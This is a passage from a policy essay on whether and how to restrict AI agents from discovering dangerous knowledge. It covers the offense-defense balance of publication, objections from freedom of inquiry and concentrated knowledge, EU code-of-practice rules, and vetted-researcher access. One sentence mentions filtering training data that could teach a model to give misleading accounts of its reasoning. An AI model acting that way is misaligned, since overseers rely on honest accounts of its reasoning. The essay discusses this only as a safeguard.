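Whether D is large compared with q·H depends on the subject. The best-known framework for judging this is in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), which examines whether publishing AI research does more to help people misuse the technology or to help others prevent misuse. It considers whether each side would have obtained the knowledge anyway, whether each could understand and apply it, whether an effective fix exists, and how much it would cost to get the fix to everyone who needs it.

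Disclosing a software flaw often does more good than harm, because the maker can usually write a patch and send it to millions of computers at almost no cost. Computer security researchers have therefore long defended publishing flaws, at least after the maker has had time to respond. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that AI researchers borrowed this conclusion without checking that it fits their own field. No one can quickly patch a weakness in the human body or in how people form beliefs.

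By these tests, a gate on learning would be a mistake for the payment flaw, which one company can quickly repair. The case for a gate is stronger with the door locks, because technicians may have to visit two million doors, and strongest with a virus that nobody can treat.

Shevlane and Dafoe also describe a "Goldilocks zone" of attackers who are skilled enough to use a published finding but not to make it themselves. Publication makes the most difference to this group. Capable AI agents probably bring some less skilled people into the zone by helping them use a finding, and take some more skilled people out by helping them rediscover it. Ding and colleagues note that the same research agent can speed up both defensive and offensive work, and that no public test measures the balance between the two for agents that run the whole research cycle themselves.

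The framework concerns publication. A gate on learning goes further because it also keeps the finding from defenders. An organisation that can fix a problem alone can get most of the defensive value while keeping the finding secret. Preventing the discovery makes most sense when even its discoverers could do nothing useful with it.

### The objection from freedom of inquiry

Many scientists would object to such a gate even if its estimated benefits outweighed its harms. Nobody can tell in advance which questions will prove valuable, and a reviewer who is blamed for disasters but never for missed discoveries will tend to refuse. The effects of wartime secrecy orders suggest that the damage from blocking research can last for years. Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) argues that, in her own field, testing cryptography to its limits strengthens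 it.

One reply is that scientists already accept limits on their methods. A doctor can't experiment on patients without their consent, however valuable the answer. But most of these rules protect people from the experiment itself and let researchers seek the same knowledge another way. A gate on dangerous knowledge restricts the knowledge itself, so it limits inquiry more.

Another reply is that the gate applies only to a tool, so a mathematician who can't ask an agent about lattices can still think about them. That is true, but it is less reassuring in a field where agents now do much of the work and researchers elsewhere can still use them. The people who use an AI agent clearly have an interest in free inquiry, whether or not the agent has one.

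A narrow gate answers the objection better than either of these arguments. Researchers lose much less if reviewers must give reasons, meet deadlines and hear appeals, and if a small group can continue the sensitive work. Goldwasser's argument is strongest in fields like cryptography, where defenders can replace whatever fails the test. It doesn't apply as easily to biology, because nobody can replace the human immune system.

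### The objection from concentrated knowledge

Another problem with letting a small group continue is that the group then knows things nobody else does. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) makes this complaint about the cryptographic weaknesses, whose details only two AI companies and some government officials know.

Outsiders then have to trust what this group tells them. The Rupture Brief points out that on December 2 the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information in its own notice, but signed a joint statement the same day that said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The two may be compatible, since a threat can be serious without being immediate, but nobody outside the group can check.

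The group may also have mixed motives. The NSA protects American communications and spies on foreign ones, so a weakness it ought to help fix may also be useful for spying. The US government already has a formal process for deciding whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it secret for intelligence work. A company with advance knowledge could also gain by protecting its own systems before its competitors can.

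This objection applies to some gates more than others. If everyone stays away from a question, nobody gains an advantage from the answer. Knowledge becomes concentrated when a gate has exceptions or when it applies only to release. Time limits would help, because a company that must publish after a fixed period can't keep its advantage forever. Including reviewers from several institutions or countries would also help, although each new reviewer could leak the finding.

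AI companies also reply that they are sharing their tools more widely. In July, OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) said that the benefits of the most advanced AI "should not be concentrated in a few companies and well-resourced labs". OpenAI offered free access to 100,000 researchers. Within two weeks it had more than 13,000 applications, covering up to 65,000 people, and decided to choose the first 10,000 by lottery. In November it expanded the programme to as many as 200,000. Wider access lets more people do research, which matters, but it doesn't let anyone outside the companies and the government examine findings that they have decided to withhold.

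### What current rules require

The most detailed rules for developers are in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Its security rules are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which applies to the most advanced models. The people who led the drafting assumed the chapter would cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

Each company that signs must write a safety framework with measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, so that the company decides in advance what to do if the model reaches it. The company may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a margin for error. Otherwise it must take measures such as restricting the model, adding safeguards or withdrawing it, and then reassess the risks.

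This gates a model's development, but the code lets companies decide how far to limit what the model learns. It lists filtering training data as one possible safeguard, alongside monitoring, refusals and restricting access to vetted users. Its example of data to filter out is material that could teach a model to give misleading accounts of its reasoning, which is undesirable behavior rather than dangerous knowledge. The code also encourages precise methods, such as ones that reduce biological risks without unduly harming useful medical abilities.

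The code pushes companies towards more discovery in one respect, by requiring open-ended tests that look for unexpected behaviour and the limits of a model's abilities. For a model that is good at cryptography, such a test could turn up a new weakness.

The code limits how long a company can hold back outside evaluators' publications. The company can't delay them by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the risk. Whoever wants more secrecy has to justify it, though the company has an interest in whether the longer delay is considered necessary.

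The reporting rules fit accidental discoveries less well. Companies must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, including the harm that resulted and who suffered it, but a dangerous finding that sits unread in a log has not harmed anyone yet. Companies must also send the office a report on each model, but they may black out parts if national security law requires it. An American company under orders to keep a weakness secret might therefore be unable to describe it to European regulators.

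The code also covers model developers but not the businesses that run agents built on their models. If the lock manufacturer's agent discovers the trick with the cold latch, the manufacturer controls the notes and the report, and the code has no rules for how the manufacturer should handle them.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish safety frameworks that tie stronger safeguards to capability thresholds. Most of these safeguards apply when a company releases a model or needs to protect its weights from theft. OpenAI's April 2025 framework also required safeguards during development for models that reach its highest capability level. But a fairly weak model could discover the lock trick by chance without reaching any of these thresholds.

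Decisions by people other than developers also matter. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could each contribute to such an attack.

### Access for vetted researchers

Companies are increasingly giving vetted users access instead of refusing everyone. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced wider access to GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model, for vetted developers and US government partners working on defence against biological threats. In October, *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* added sponsored access for eligible university laboratories. The approach resembles the Biosecurity Data Levels, except that the company controls access to a model instead of a dataset.

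Vetting should reduce the number of wrongly stopped projects, because a legitimate laboratory can get answers that the public can't. It should also make a dangerous finding less likely to reach someone who would misuse it. No one has published measurements of either effect.

Being a scientist isn't enough to justify access. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons development. So a company that vets its users still has to monitor what they do.

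Vetting also doesn't predict what an agent will discover while working for an honest user. Laboratories with the best reasons for access often study the most hazardous subjects, so their agents are probably more likely than most to find something dangerous by accident.
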